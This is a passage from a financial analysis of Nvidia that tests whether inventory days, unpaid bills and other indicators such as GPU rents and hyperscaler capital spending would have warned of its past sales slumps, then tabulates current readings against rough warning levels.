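All of these measures depend on Nvidia's bookkeeping. In November the press reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, was looking into the company's accounting. Dark Nakano, citing Reuters, says the inquiry concerns how Nvidia reports where its sales come from and how it helps customers pay. The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. Until it ends, figures that Nvidia doesn't produce, such as rents and its customers'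 capex, deserve extra weight.

### Would these measures have worked before?

The next table shows the two balance-sheet measures for the three quarters before each of Nvidia's slumps, and for two recent periods when sales kept growing. The inventory figures from 2021 onwards come from OpenCapital, and the rest come from Nvidia's accounts.

| Three quarters ending in | Inventory days | Days sales outstanding | Revenue in the next quarter |
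|---|---|---|---|
| April, July and October 2018 | 64, 86, 102 | 35, 48, 63 | −31% |
| October 2021, January and May 2022 | 82, 90, 101 | 51, 55, 60 | −19% |
| April, July and October 2025 | 59, 106, 119 | 46, 54, 53 | +20% |
| January, April and July 2026 | 114, 115, 119 | 51, 45, 60 | +20% |

Inventory days and days sales outstanding both rose before the slumps of 2018 and 2022, giving investors one or two quarters' notice. But an investor who relied on these measures would also have sold in 2025, when inventory days doubled in six months, and missed a doubling of revenue. In July 2026 inventory days were higher than before either slump, and days sales outstanding matched their May 2022 level, yet revenue then grew by another 20%.

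Another clue in 2018 was that the amount customers owed Nvidia rose by about 80% between April and October while its revenue was almost flat, which is hard to attribute to growth. But Nvidia was launching a new generation of gaming cards that autumn, which was a reasonable explanation for both the extra stock and the late deliveries.

Nvidia's revenue was still growing in the spring of 2022, so it gave no sign of a downturn. The company forecast that revenue would fall 2% in the quarter to July from the quarter before, and blamed the war in Ukraine and lockdowns in China for about $500 million of lost sales. Revenue did fall, but it came in 17% below the forecast.

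Inventory days were not very useful once that slump began. They fell to 93 in July 2022 because Nvidia's write-down had raised its costs. Without the write-down, they would have been above 140. They reached about 212 in January 2023, shortly before the largest boom in the company's history.

Cisco's inventory was a clearer warning sign. It doubled from about $1.2 billion in July 2000 to $2.5 billion in January 2001, while quarterly sales rose by 18%. Inventory days rose from roughly 55 to 90. Managers could attribute this to the component shortage, much as Nvidia can now. In February 2001 Cisco told investors to expect flat or slightly lower sales in the next quarter, but sales fell by 30%.

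Inventory provisions have given little useful warning. The one before Nvidia's 2018–19 drop was too small to alarm many people, and the large charge in 2022 came in the same quarter as the fall in sales. No downturn followed the H20 charge in 2025.

Five episodes are far too few to calculate how often a given reading is followed by a slump. They do suggest that inventory and unpaid bills reliably show when something has changed at Nvidia, but not whether customers want fewer chips.

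### Readings and warning levels

The warning levels below are rough judgements from these cases, and nobody has tested them as a system.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Warning level | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker buyers' borrowing costs | Rising; Oracle one notch above junk | Lenders refuse to finance new sites | Early, with many false alarms |
| Lab fundraising | Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November | A leading lab raises far less than it sought | Early, but tests are rare |
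| Hyperscalers' capex forecasts | About $730 billion for the current year, with more planned for 2027 | Two of the four cut plans without blaming late construction | Good |
| Rent for the newest widely available GPU | B300 up more than 60% since launch | Down by a quarter in six months | Good, but public data are thin |
| Utilisation | Full, according to Nvidia | Several clouds report idle machines | Poor, because it can stay high in a glut |
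| Memory prices | Contract prices still rising | Spot prices stay below contract prices while shipments fall | Fair |
| Nvidia's next-quarter forecast | Weekly sales up 4% | Weekly sales down | Good, but late |
| Days sales outstanding | 60 in July; perhaps 55 to 63 in October | Above 70, or rising quickly while sales are flat | Poor alone |
| Inventory days | 119 in July | Above 140, with finished goods rising | Poor alone |
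| Customer advances | $15.6 billion in half a year | Down by half while Nvidia still reports a shortage | Untested |
| Inventory provisions | About 1% of revenue in July | Above 3% without a new export rule | Good, but late |
| Supply commitments | 147 weeks of forecast cost | Rising while the sales forecast falls | Shows the possible damage, not the timing |

None of the indicators has clearly reached its warning level. Borrowing costs and days sales outstanding are the closest.

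The most convincing warning would be falling rents for the newest GPUs, lower capital spending forecasts from at least two hyperscalers, and a rise in Nvidia's stock of finished goods, all together. Weak demand would explain all three, while the harmless explanations for each contradict one another. If hyperscalers were spending less only because their buildings were late, computing would stay scarce and rents would hold up. If rents were falling only because Nvidia had delivered many new racks, its stock of finished goods would be shrinking. If Nvidia were building up stock for a launch that customers were awaiting, those customers would not be cutting their budgets.
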